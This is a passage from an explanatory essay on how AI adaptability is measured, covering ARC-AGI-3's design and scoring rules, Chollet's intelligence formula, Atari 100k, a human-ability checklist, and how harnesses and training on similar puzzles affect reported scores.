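| 7.8% | Semi-private set | Official |
| 13.3% | Public set | Official |
| 38.3% | Public set | OpenAI's, with retained reasoning and compaction |

Under its testing policy, ARC Prize bases official scores on the semi-private games, which it does not publish but sends to companies' models for testing. On the public games, which anyone can play, the two settings nearly tripled the score, from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48%.

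The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the 38.3% with the official 7.8%, and with the official 30.2% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, without mentioning that the scores came from different games. The first comparison makes the settings appear to have raised the score almost fivefold. The second cannot establish which model was better, because the two models played different games and used different harnesses.

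ARC Prize considers the public games harder and expects models to score lower on them, but GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher, at 13.3% versus 7.8%. This may be because developers can study the public games and train on similar ones. There are also only 25 public games, so a few unusual results could shift the average.

OpenAI had an interest in a high score and reported results only for the public games, but a later test by ARC Prize supports the main finding. On the semi-private games, GPT-6 Astra's best score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% when the harness retained reasoning and used compaction. On the games Astra solved both with and without these features, it used 49% fewer tokens with them.

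It is debatable whether the improvement should be credited to the model or to the software around it. According to The Decoder, Chollet says testers may use general settings available to every customer, but not a harness built for the benchmark. The Decoder also reported an earlier test that shows why he excludes such harnesses. A harness made by hand for one game took Claude Opus 4.6 to 97.1% on that game, but the model scored 0% on an unfamiliar one. People had built knowledge of the game into that harness. Retained reasoning and compaction add no such knowledge, so the model still has to discover the rules, but it no longer has to rediscover them at every move.

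### What the model keeps and what it already knows

Most of what a model learns during use disappears afterwards. The model that completed the lines of words will not know the rule in a new conversation. AdA's memory resets when it moves to a new task, and the ARChitects' model would start its hundredth puzzle with no benefit from the previous 99. Compaction loses information even within one task, since a summary may leave out a detail that matters later.

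Developers can save a model's notes and add them to future conversations, but the model has to read them each time, and the notes may not capture skills that are hard to put into words. To make a lasting change to the weights, a developer has to train the model again, which costs money and can make it forget some of what it learned before. An advantage of temporary learning is that mistakes and bad instructions disappear when the conversation ends.

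Success during use also depends on what the model learned earlier. ARC Prize argued in April 2026 that reasoning models do well in fields where the underlying model has learned enough and answers can be checked exactly. It also reported that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, while solving one of its ARC puzzles, correctly matched numbers to the colours that ARC uses, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. This suggests that the training data contained a good deal of ARC material, though it does not show that the data included that particular puzzle.

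A private set of puzzle games called Witness gives some evidence of the same dependence. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move. It scored below its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Guanghan Ning, who created Witness, thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, but his test cannot show what Anthropic trained the model on.

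ARC Prize says that people's reasoning, by contrast, is not bound by their knowledge of a field. That seems too strong. Someone who knows nothing about company law will reason badly about a merger, and ARC Prize's own games rely on players already understanding objects, gravity and simple geometry. People and models both need prior knowledge, and how far each can get beyond it is an open question. GPT-6 Astra's later results suggest that models can now get further than ARC Prize's argument implied, at least in small games with fixed rules.

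A user can supply some of the missing knowledge by putting a manual or a set of records into the context. The model can then work with material that was never in its training data, if it fits in the context and the model already knows enough to understand it.

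## How adaptability is measured

A high score on a known task is weak evidence of adaptability because, as Chollet argues, developers can obtain it with built-in knowledge or extra training data. In an extreme case, a program could store a huge number of situations from a video game, each with a good move, and respond to any new situation with the move stored for the most similar one. With enough stored situations, it would play well, and adding more would raise its score further without making it any better at learning a second game.

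OpenAI Five beat top human players at the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice. It played a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people well below champion level found ways to beat it reliably within days. Its victories were evidence of skill, but a measure of adaptability would have to account for how much it had practiced and what it could do outside that practice.

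### Chollet's formula

Because Chollet's definition of intelligence rests on efficient learning, his formula is in effect a measure of adaptability. For a system that has to reach a set level of skill, it is:

intelligence = average over tasks of [ ω × θ × Σ p × GD / (P + E) ]

θ is the level of skill at which the tester counts a task as solved, and ω is the value that the tester places on solving it. The sum, Σ, runs over every possible course of training that gets the system to that level, and p is the probability of each. A system that reaches the required level only half the time therefore gets roughly half the credit.

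GD is generalisation difficulty, P is the system's prior knowledge of the task, and E is its experience with the task. Chollet defines all three through algorithmic complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. Write H(S) for the length of the shortest program, S, that solves the task, and H(S | X) for the amount of program still to be written by someone who already has X. Then:

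P = [ H(S) − H(S | starting system) ] / H(S)

GD = H(S | starting system, shortest program that fits the training) / H(S)

E = Σ over training steps of [ H(S | system) − H(S | system, new data) ] / H(S)

Generalisation difficulty, the least familiar of these, arises when the simplest program that fits the training examples has to change before it can pass the test. In one of Chollet's examples, a program is trained on two numbers, −0.75 labelled "false" and 0.15 labelled "true". The shortest rule that fits both is "true if above zero", but it fails on the test number, −0.1, which is labelled "true". A longer program that stored both examples and copied the label of the nearer one would have passed.

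E counts only information that is both relevant to the task and new to the system. If a system learns everything it needs from the first ten steps of a hundred-step course, the remaining ninety repetitive steps add nothing to its E, whereas all hundred steps count for a system that needs them all.

Suppose the shortest solution to a task is 1,000 bits long. Two systems start with knowledge that would save 200 of those bits, so P is 0.2 for both. Given the starting system and the shortest program that fits the training, writing the solution would still take 400 bits, so GD is 0.4. The faster learner succeeds after experience of 0.4, and the slower one after 0.8. Leaving aside the other terms, the faster learner scores 0.4 / (0.2 + 0.4), or about 0.67, and the slower one scores 0.4 / (0.2 + 0.8), or 0.40. A third system, whose developers had built in 90% of the solution, could score at most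 0.1 / 0.9, or about 0.11, because GD cannot exceed the missing 10%. If they had built in the whole solution, GD and the score would be zero, however well the system performed.

Nobody can calculate these scores for a real system, because GD, P and E depend on finding the shortest program for an arbitrary output, and no general method can do that. Compressing data gives an upper limit on its complexity, but the true value could be much lower. Estimating P would be especially hard for a large language model, since a tester would have to work out how much information about the task its billions of weights already contain. Chollet accepts that fully quantifying prior knowledge is generally impractical. Testers can estimate how often a system reaches the required skill by training it repeatedly, though this is expensive. The remaining terms, ω and θ, are matters of choice.

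The formula also omits computing power, time, energy and risk. Chollet lists these as possible additions, but in 2019 he thought that efficient use of information was the most useful thing to measure. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply to Chollet written as a dialogue, expresses doubt that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but treats it as one sign of intelligence.

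To compare two systems, Chollet advises choosing tasks that both can learn, setting a skill level that both can reach, and making sure that they start with similar knowledge. He considers the system that needs less experience to reach that level more intelligent.

### The design of ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, the set of puzzle games from the previous section, is a working substitute for the formula. It measures experience by the number of actions a player takes in an unfamiliar game. The April 2026 paper *ARC-AGI-3* calls this action efficiency and uses it as a proxy for data, time, computing power and risk.

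Each game appears on a 64 by 64 grid in up to 16 colours. A player has up to five keys, an undo button and the ability to select a cell, though some games offer fewer controls. Nothing moves between turns, so reflexes don't matter. In official tests, a model is told that it is playing a game and should win, but not how the game works or what counts as winning. It has to explore, work out the rules, decide what to aim for and plan how to get there.

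ARC Prize published 25 of the 135 games and kept 110 private, 55 for testing companies' models and 55 for its competition. To show why it doesn't base official scores on the public games, it released a program that has no adaptability but scores 100% on all of them by replaying human moves. The private games use mostly different mechanics, so practice on the public ones should help less. The paper describes the public games as easier for both people and AI, which conflicts with ARC Prize's statement above that they are harder.

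ARC Prize tried to limit the knowledge that players need. The games assume a basic understanding of objects, geometry, simple physics and things that act with a purpose. They contain no words, numbers or familiar pictures such as keys, and they do not rely on colour conventions such as green for "go". This makes the test fairer but does not equalise prior knowledge, because an adult tester may have played many video games and a model may have trained on millions of puzzles.

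Designers also had to make every game different from existing video games and from the others in the set. They counted two games in the set as too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than the two separate solutions combined. For example, two games with 400-line solutions would fail this test if a single program of 400 lines or fewer solved both. The test resembles Chollet's use of program length, but it relies on programs that people wrote rather than the shortest possible ones, so the designers might miss a shared solution that a clever programmer could find.

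Another set of checks was meant to catch games that a player could win by luck. Software played each game randomly for up to a million steps, and it was not supposed to beat any level after the first. ARC Prize's general limit was one random win in 10,000 tries, though it allowed easier opening levels because they serve as tutorials. Random play beats the first level of a game called ls20 once in 355 tries.

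### The human baseline

ARC Prize tested the games on members of the public in San Francisco and planned for ten people to try each game. Participants received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed. They had one attempt at each game, with a prompt to finish after 20 minutes and a cut-off at 30. ARC Prize included a game in the set only if at least two people completed every level.

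The statement that humans can solve 100% of the ARC-AGI-3 games means that each game was solved by at least one person, not that a typical person can solve them all. ARC Prize Foundation's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people completed 145 of 342 plays, or about 42%, across the 25 public games. All ten players completed r11l, but only two of 12 completed sp80.

ARC Prize revised the baseline between March and April 2026. The baseline for each level had been the number of actions the second-best player took. But in at least one level, an unlucky early choice could rule out the shortest route, so a player who reasoned well could still score badly. ARC Prize switched to the median player. It also raised the maximum level score from 100% to 115%, so that one poor level would not spoil an otherwise excellent game. ARC Prize says the two changes raised scores by about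 half a percentage point for both people and AI.

The median covers only people who completed the level, which on a hard final level leaves out most of those who started the game. In sp80, the baseline for the last level comes from one of just two people. A model that matches the baseline on every level therefore does better than the typical tester, who often did not finish.

### The scoring rule

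ARC Prize scores each level separately. If the human baseline is h actions and the AI takes a actions, the formula is:

level score = min(1.15, h / a)²

An AI scores zero on any level it does not complete. The square penalises wasted actions heavily, so an AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. As printed, the formula allows a score of up to 1.15², or about 132%, but the accompanying text gives the maximum as 115%. The difference affects the score only when an AI beats the human baseline by more than about 7%.

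Later levels count for more, because they require players to combine what they learned earlier. The weight, w, of a level is its number, so level 1 has a weight of 1 and level 5 has a weight of 5. The score for a game, which ARC Prize calls an environment, is the lower of two values:

environment score = min( Σ w for completed levels / Σ w for all levels, Σ (w × level score) / Σ w for all levels )

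The first value is a cap that stops an AI from making up for unfinished levels by being very efficient on the others. The total score is the average of the environment scores:

total score = Σ environment scores / number of environments

Suppose a game has five levels and an agent, meaning an AI that takes actions, completes the first four:

| Level and weight | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
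|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 15 | 30 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 25 | 100 | 0.0625 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 30 | Failed | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 2.5 and the weights add up to 15, so the agent scores 2.5/15, or 16.7%. The cap is 10/15, or 66.7%, so it doesn't affect the score. The agent solved four levels out of five, yet its score is far below 80%. Without the squaring, it would have scored 30%.

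An agent that matched the human baseline on the first two levels and then got stuck would score 3/15, or 20%, and rank above the agent in the table despite solving only half as many levels. That ranking makes sense if the aim is to measure efficient learning, but the scores do not measure the share of the game solved.

The five-level example follows the paper's formula, but the design rules require at least six levels per game, and the public games have six to ten. The same formula applies to longer games, with more weights.

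To save money, ARC Prize stops an agent that takes more than five times the median human number of actions on a level. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the effect on scores negligible, because a level completed that slowly would earn at most 4%. This is true of the level itself, but agents must complete the levels in order, so one stopped on level 3 of a five-level game also loses its chance at levels 4 and 5, which carry 60% of the weight. The limit could therefore seriously understate the ability of an agent that learns slowly at first and then plays well.

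This rule counts only moves that affect the game as actions, so reasoning does not add to the count. An agent that spends $100 on each move gets the same score as one that spends a few cents, if both make the same number of moves. ARC Prize publishes the cost of each run beside the score, but readers have to decide how much extra cost a better score is worth.

Narrow systems can take ARC-AGI-3 if they can process the grid and choose actions. A fairly small network that learned which actions would change the grid won a preview competition in 2025 with a score of 12.58%, but the official leaderboard excludes systems that developers prepared specially for these games. A protein-folding system such as AlphaFold could not take part, so ARC-AGI-3 offers no way to compare its adaptability with a language model's.

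### Learning curves and Atari 100k

A learning curve shows how performance changes as a system gains experience. Researchers can compare curves directly, or give every system the same amount of experience and compare the results, as Atari 100k does. An agent can take 100,000 steps in each of 26 old Atari games. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) converts this to 111 minutes of play per game. A professional human tester practiced for about two hours before setting the scores used for comparison. The older standard allowed 50 million steps, or about 39 days of play, according to *Uncovering RL Integration in SSL Loss* (2024).

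Because games award points differently, researchers convert each result to a human-normalised score:

(agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

A score of 0 means the agent did no better than random play, and 1 means it matched the human tester. In Pong, random play averages −20.7 and the human reference is 14.6, so an agent that averages 0 gets 20.7/35.3, or about 0.59. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) still uses these reference values.

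*Fast and Data Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Pixels via Non-Parametric Value Approximation* (2022) reports results for one agent that show why the step budget matters. In Assault, a shooting game, the agent's human-normalised score was about 0.50 after 100,000 steps but only 0.61 after a million. In Asterix, it rose from 0.08 to 0.37 over the same interval. A tester who stopped at 100,000 steps would see a large gap between the two games but not know that the agent was still improving quickly at Asterix.

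Some researchers have tried to reduce the curve to a single ratio. *Generalized Data Distribution Iteration* (2022) criticises agents that train on 100 billion frames, which is 52.7 years of play, longer than Atari games had existed. It proposes dividing an agent's score by the number of frames it trained on. This penalises heavy training, but it can also favour an agent that learns very little. An agent that scores 0.1 after 1,000 frames has a ratio ten times higher than one that reaches the human score of 1.0 after 100,000. Chollet's measure avoids this problem by fixing the level of skill.

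Atari 100k limits how much an agent can play but not how much computing power it can use. An agent can store its experience and train on it repeatedly, so extra computation can partly replace extra play. An early agent called DQN updated its network once every four steps, while BBF, built by Schwarzer and colleagues, made eight updates per step. BBF exceeded the human level on an average that left out the best and worst quarters of the results, after training for about ten hours on half of one powerful graphics processor. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) had earlier introduced EfficientZero, which reached human level with the same amount of play but needed four graphics processors and about 512 processor cores for around 8.5 hours.

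A trimmed average can also hide failures. As of 2023, no agent had matched the human tester on all 26 games without far more than two hours of play. The games are well known too, so researchers could tune an agent to them. Schwarzer and colleagues checked for this by running BBF on 29 other Atari games. These were harder, but most of BBF's design choices helped even more on them than on the original 26.

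The test can compare a narrow system with a general one if both can play the games, but it limits experience only during the steps it counts. *Pretraining Representations for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2021) cites work in which agents explored without rewards before those steps began. A large language model would likewise bring everything it had learned from text, possibly including guides to the games, and the human tester brought a lifetime of experience. An agent that starts from random weights and almost matches such competitors may be the better learner, despite its lower score. The results also don't show whether a system could learn anything other than an Atari game, since researchers normally train a separate network for each game, as DeepMind did with AlphaZero.

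### A checklist of human abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues based their ten equally weighted abilities on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying how people's results on many different mental tests go together. The totals given earlier for GPT-4 and GPT-5 break down as follows:

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
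| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

Most of these points measure what a system can already do. Hendrycks and colleagues call one part of on-the-spot reasoning "adaptation", and it comes closer to testing learning. It uses the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a person has to work out whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number from being told "right" or "wrong". Both models scored zero, but the test is worth only 1% of the total, and only 11% together with memory storage.

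The total score depends heavily on how the abilities are weighted. If memory storage counted for half the total and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5's score would drop from 57% to about 32%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* similarly argues that the underlying theory, though it comes from decades of research on people, does not determine how to weight the abilities, combine the scores or adapt human tests to machines. Hendrycks and colleagues also specify what to test but not the exact questions, so two testers could reach different totals for the same model.

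The checklist can place narrow and general systems on one scale, but the scale mainly measures breadth. A chess program would score close to zero even if it had learned chess from very few games. So would AlphaZero, although its algorithm could learn three different games from scratch. The score is more useful for comparing general-purpose systems, since it can show that a model that excels at mathematics has no lasting memory.

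The checklist deliberately leaves out physical skills. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory abilities from the human theory's list of 16, which includes smell and touch. The checklist also ignores the cost of training and running a system. Its speed category covers how quickly a system reads, writes or reacts, so a developer could improve that part of the score by using more hardware.

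### Speed of adaptation

Goldfeder and colleagues would judge systems by how fast they adapt instead of by such checklists, but they don't supply a formula or a test. They also don't say whether speed should be measured in hours, examples, attempts or computing power.

Measuring learning by elapsed time can lead to the opposite conclusion from measuring it by the amount of experience used. AlphaZero learned chess in far less time than a person who takes ten years to become a strong player, but it needed far more games than a person could play in a lifetime, and thousands of chips to generate them. If developers nearly halved its training time by doubling the number of chips, the algorithm would be no better at learning.

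Speed could be a good way to compare a narrow system with a general one. A tester could give both the same new task and record the time, data and computing power each used to reach a set level of performance. The general system might have an advantage from its broad training, so the tester would also have to report what each system had learned beforehand. The result would apply only to that task. Unless the tester also reported the range of tasks each system could learn, a system that could learn only one kind of task, but did so in minutes, might look more adaptable than one that took an hour but could learn thousands.

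Goldfeder and colleagues also disagree with Chollet about using people as the standard. They argue that human baselines could restrict testing to tasks people happen to be good at, while machines may improve by methods people do not use. But their own definition requires a system to adapt until it exceeds humans at any task humans can do, so a tester would still need human results to know when the system had succeeded. For useful tasks that no human can do, the tester would have to choose another level of performance before timing the system.

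## What the tests have found

AI systems took about five years to do well on ARC-AGI-1, which Chollet released in 2019. ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, and by September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9% on it under one of two test set-ups.

| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | o3 | 75.7% (87.5% with far more computing) |
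| ARC-AGI-1 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2025 | NVARC's competition entry | 24% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | By July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
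| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

*ARC Prize 2025* reports that NVARC scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 with a small model that cost $0.20 per puzzle, so the later scores reflect bigger budgets as well as better models. Scores also depend heavily on the type of test. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that in July the model solved over 90% of the puzzles that came with worked examples, but scored only 30.2% on games where it had to work out the goal for itself.

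The launch scores for ARC-AGI-3 were too low to rank the models. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* originally listed Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first with 0.37% and Opus 4.6 with 0.25%. After ARC Prize changed the human baseline in April, *ARC-AGI-3* listed Opus 4.6 first with 0.50% and Gemini second with 0.40%.

A model can also make some progress and still score below 1%, because the scoring rule gives early levels little weight and squares the penalty for wasted moves. In a six-level game, the first level carries 1/21 of the weight. A model that finished only that level, using three times as many moves as a human, would score 1/21 × 1/9, or about 0.5%. The launch scores are therefore about what you would expect from models that slowly completed some of the opening levels and then stopped.

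People finished only about 42% of their plays of the public games, and OpenAI estimated that the average tester would score 48%. *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, by Alberto, called Sol's 7.8% terribly low on the grounds that humans reliably score above 90%, which is much higher than these results. If the private games are about as hard for people as the public ones, Astra beat the average tester even at 62.7%.

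All these ARC-AGI-3 scores come from commercial models. ARC Prize 2026, a competition for open-source systems, uses a separate set of 55 private games. ARC Prize awarded a first milestone prize of $37,500 partway through. It set the entry deadline for November 2 and the results for December 4, 2026.

### What earlier models got wrong

ARC Prize examined 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 to find out why they scored so badly. In the most common failure, according to *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, a model worked out what an action did but not how it fitted into the game. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* gives an example from the game cd82. Opus 4.7 had found by step 4 that one action rotated a container, and by step 6 it had found that another poured paint. But it never worked out that it had to line up the container and dip it to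 reproduce a target picture.

Models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 took ls20, a game about key combinations, for the arcade game Breakout, in which a ball knocks out bricks, and chose its moves accordingly. In other runs, models mistook games for Tetris, Pong and Frogger. The models' broad knowledge hurt their play in these cases, because a loose visual resemblance led them to apply the wrong part of it. Sometimes a model beat a level without learning which of its actions had worked.

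The harness may have contributed to these failures. A model that loses its private reasoning after every move will have more trouble connecting a discovery at step 4 with one at step 6. OpenAI also used cd82 to show the effect of its two settings, and GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels in that demonstration. Sol was newer than the two models in ARC Prize's analysis, so the settings may not fully explain its success.

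### One model under two harnesses

ARC Prize ran Astra on the same semi-private games under two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same short instructions and carries its written replies forward, so the model can leave itself notes. The Provider Adapter harness also retains the model's reasoning and uses compaction. Because the notes remain under the Standard harness, Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* overstates the limitation when it describes that test as stripping out the model's memory after every move.

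OpenAI lets customers choose how much a model reasons before each reply. ARC Prize reported these scores and costs:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% for $37,317 | 98.4% for $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% for $48,090 | 98.4% for $19,285 |

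Going from medium to maximum effort raised the score by 24 points under the Standard harness but made almost no difference under the Provider Adapter. A plausible reason is that the Standard harness makes the model rebuild its plan from notes before every move, which it does more reliably with more reasoning. Maximum effort also cost less, because the model needed fewer moves and therefore fewer calls.

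TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter even when reasoning effort was set to "none". Since there was little or no private reasoning to preserve at that setting, most of the gain must have come from something else, perhaps a fuller record of the game. The adapter runs were also about 3.66 times faster on games that Astra solved under both harnesses.

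Both tests used the same weights, so the 37-point gap comes from the software. But the Provider Adapter contains no knowledge of the games, so Astra must have worked out nearly all the rules itself, and the Standard harness kept it from fully using what it had found. The Standard score of 62.7% is better for comparing models from different companies, since they all face the same conditions, while the Provider Adapter score of 99.9% is a better guide to what a customer could get from Astra on similar tasks.

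Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW acknowledged that it had mixed the harnesses in this way. Under the Standard harness, the score still rose eightfold in about two months, from 7.8% to 62.7%.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, ARC Prize wanted official scores to involve no special harness because, it argued, a future AGI would not need task-specific help. But it also expected the best general ideas from outside software to move into the companies' own products. *ARC-AGI-3* cites the example of step-by-step reasoning, which researchers first applied to GPT-3 from outside and which later became part of OpenAI's o1. If that continues, the boundary between a model and its software will keep moving, which will change what a model's score means.

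Chollet has accepted general-purpose settings on those terms. In a response to OpenAI's results, quoted by The Decoder, he said that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue", but that he can live with it if the settings and costs are clear. The scores then remain informative for buyers but are less useful for finding out which model learns best.

Outside developers have claimed similar results with their own harnesses. Strands Agents, which makes software for building AI agents, claims 99.95% with a harness that records bad moves in a log for the agent to consult. A company's own claim deserves less weight than a result that ARC Prize has verified, especially if the company tested on the public games.

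### How Astra played

According to ARC Prize, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. This figure must come from the Provider Adapter runs, because a model that beat the baseline on 96% of levels could not score as low as 62.7%. The median includes only people who finished the level, so Astra was being compared with the more successful players.

At launch, ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える* reported that Astra used 51.7% fewer actions than people on average. The headline score could not reflect an advantage this large because the scoring rule stops giving extra credit once an AI is about 15% more efficient than the baseline.

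ARC Prize also examined how Astra kept track of the games and found that it wrote down their mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for recording positions and planning moves. In a game called s5i5, one of its notes began "L8: hub q2 (8↓)", which recorded the level and the direction of a central hub. Astra also noted the lengths of the moving parts and which control operated each one. Opus 4.7, by contrast, had found individual effects in the game cd82 but failed to combine them into a set of rules.

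Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, quotes the s5i5 note with approval. He is a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of large language models who has argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world. He considers Astra a real advance but says the key question is how robust this ability is. He expects it to work best where a computer can check the answer, and to run into many problems with open-ended, real-world tasks.

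Astra learned the games in fewer moves than people did, but at several times the price. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game. ARC Prize's human testers cost roughly $50 per game or less, since each paid session had room for at least three games.

### Training on similar puzzles

A developer could also raise a model's score by training it on puzzles like those in the test. *ARC-AGI-3* explains how this could work for the first two ARC tests, even though their official puzzles are private. The developer has a model invent and solve new puzzles in the same style, checks the solutions with a program, and trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers. The developer then repeats the process. After millions of puzzles, a private puzzle may closely resemble one the model has already practised, leaving it little to work out.

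ARC Prize believes that something like this happened, whether or not the companies intended it. Its main evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's colour code in its reasoning, writing "Target is Green (3)" and "Pattern is Magenta (6)", although the prompt did not supply the code. This is unlikely to be luck, because even given the ten colours, the chance of guessing both numbers correctly would be only 1 in 90.

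Gemini had clearly learned about ARC's format in training. That could have happened without any special effort by Google, because ARC's public puzzles, with their colour code, have been online since 2019 and many researchers have written about them. The evidence does not show how much practice the model had or how many points the practice added to its score.

For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize tried to measure how far human help could raise a score. It hired researchers to build general harnesses using three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33, and then tested the harnesses on the whole public set. With one of these, the hand-made harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of TR87 but 0% on another game, BP35. Without the harness, the model scored 0% on both.

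A model that scored 97.1% could read the grids and operate the controls, so its failures had some other cause. ARC Prize also concludes that such harnesses work on games their builders have seen but not on others, and The Decoder described the first game as a known one. This example does not clearly support that conclusion, because neither TR87 nor BP35 is among the three games that ARC Prize says the researchers worked from. It does show that a strategy people had built in could solve one game completely and be useless in another.

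Suspicion of training on similar games is strongest for Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2%, up from 1.5% for Opus 4.8. The Decoder points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after ARC-AGI-3's format became public. Anthropic could have paid people to label useful actions and recoveries from mistakes in similar games, then used reinforcement learning to reward exploring and discovering rules. This is conjecture, and Anthropic has not explained the improvement.

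Results from Guanghan Ning's private Witness games are consistent with the suspicion. Opus 5 scored 43.4, a statistical tie with Anthropic's own Fable 5 and with Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, although it had clearly beaten Fable 5 on ARC-AGI-3. It also did worse than the older Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. If Opus 5 had become much better at learning new games in general, it should have scored clearly higher on Witness too. But Witness is one person's benchmark, and the worse result on a single game could be due to chance.

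A smaller private test points the other way. The blogger derekjames, in *My Text-Based Adventure Benchmark Cracked by Claude Opus 5*, reports that Opus 5 solved a text adventure he wrote. The player must collect three keys from ten rooms, one of which rotates when someone turns a crank in the room next to it. Text adventures are a familiar type of game, though, and he had been publishing posts about this one since April.

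ARC Prize addresses the problem by making the private games differ from the public ones and keeping specially prepared systems off its official leaderboard. It can inspect a harness but not a company's training data, and it promises in its paper to discount direct preparation only "to the extent possible". In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credits its new model to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, a description too general to show whether the training included similar games.

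Practice on similar games could not explain all of Astra's result. The model had to discover the private games' rules during play, and practice cannot account for the difference between the two harnesses, because the weights were the same in both. But practice could have taught Astra how to explore small grid worlds. DeepMind's AdA learned to adapt this way, by practising on tasks from a pool of 25 billion, and then struggled with a type of situation it had rarely met. A model can therefore be highly adaptable within the family of tasks it trained on and much less adaptable elsewhere.

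Chollet distinguishes tasks that are new to a system from tasks that are also new to its developers. The private games were new to Astra, but OpenAI already knew their format by September, so it remains uncertain how widely the ability extends. A private test in a format that no developer had prepared for would give better evidence.

### Learning outside puzzle games

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said after the launch that people might look back on Astra as the arrival of AGI. ARC Prize has said the result does not prove AGI, because its games, unlike the real world, are closed and have fixed rules. Business Standard reports that the same model scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a multi-step process. These tests measure skill more than learning, since office work is well represented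 in training data, but they do show that a model can learn almost any ARC-AGI-3 game and still fail at much ordinary work.

CL-bench, which researchers at Tencent and Fudan University released in early 2026, tests learning more directly. Each task puts new material in the prompt, such as the rules of an invented game or an unfamiliar technical procedure, and the model must apply it. The models tested failed most of the tasks. They are older than GPT-5.6 and Astra, so the results are a poor guide to current systems. The failures are still informative because the prompt contained everything the model needed. The difficulty in CL-bench lies in applying long and detailed rules correctly, whereas the player in an ARC-AGI-3 game has to find the rules.

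More recent results come from professional tasks in which the model has to use facts from documents. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to Astra, on November 17. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes its results on AA-AnalystAgent, a test based on real spreadsheets and reports. In one task, the model has to determine California's spending on medical transport under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, by finding the right figures in the state's expenditure reports. According to OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra was correct on all five of its attempts for 62.5% of the questions.

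That standard is demanding, because a model with an independent 80% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt would get all five right only about 33% of the time. The result suggests that the new model can use unfamiliar facts fairly reliably. It does not show that the model could learn an unfamiliar profession from a manual, because the methods of spreadsheet analysis would have been familiar from training.

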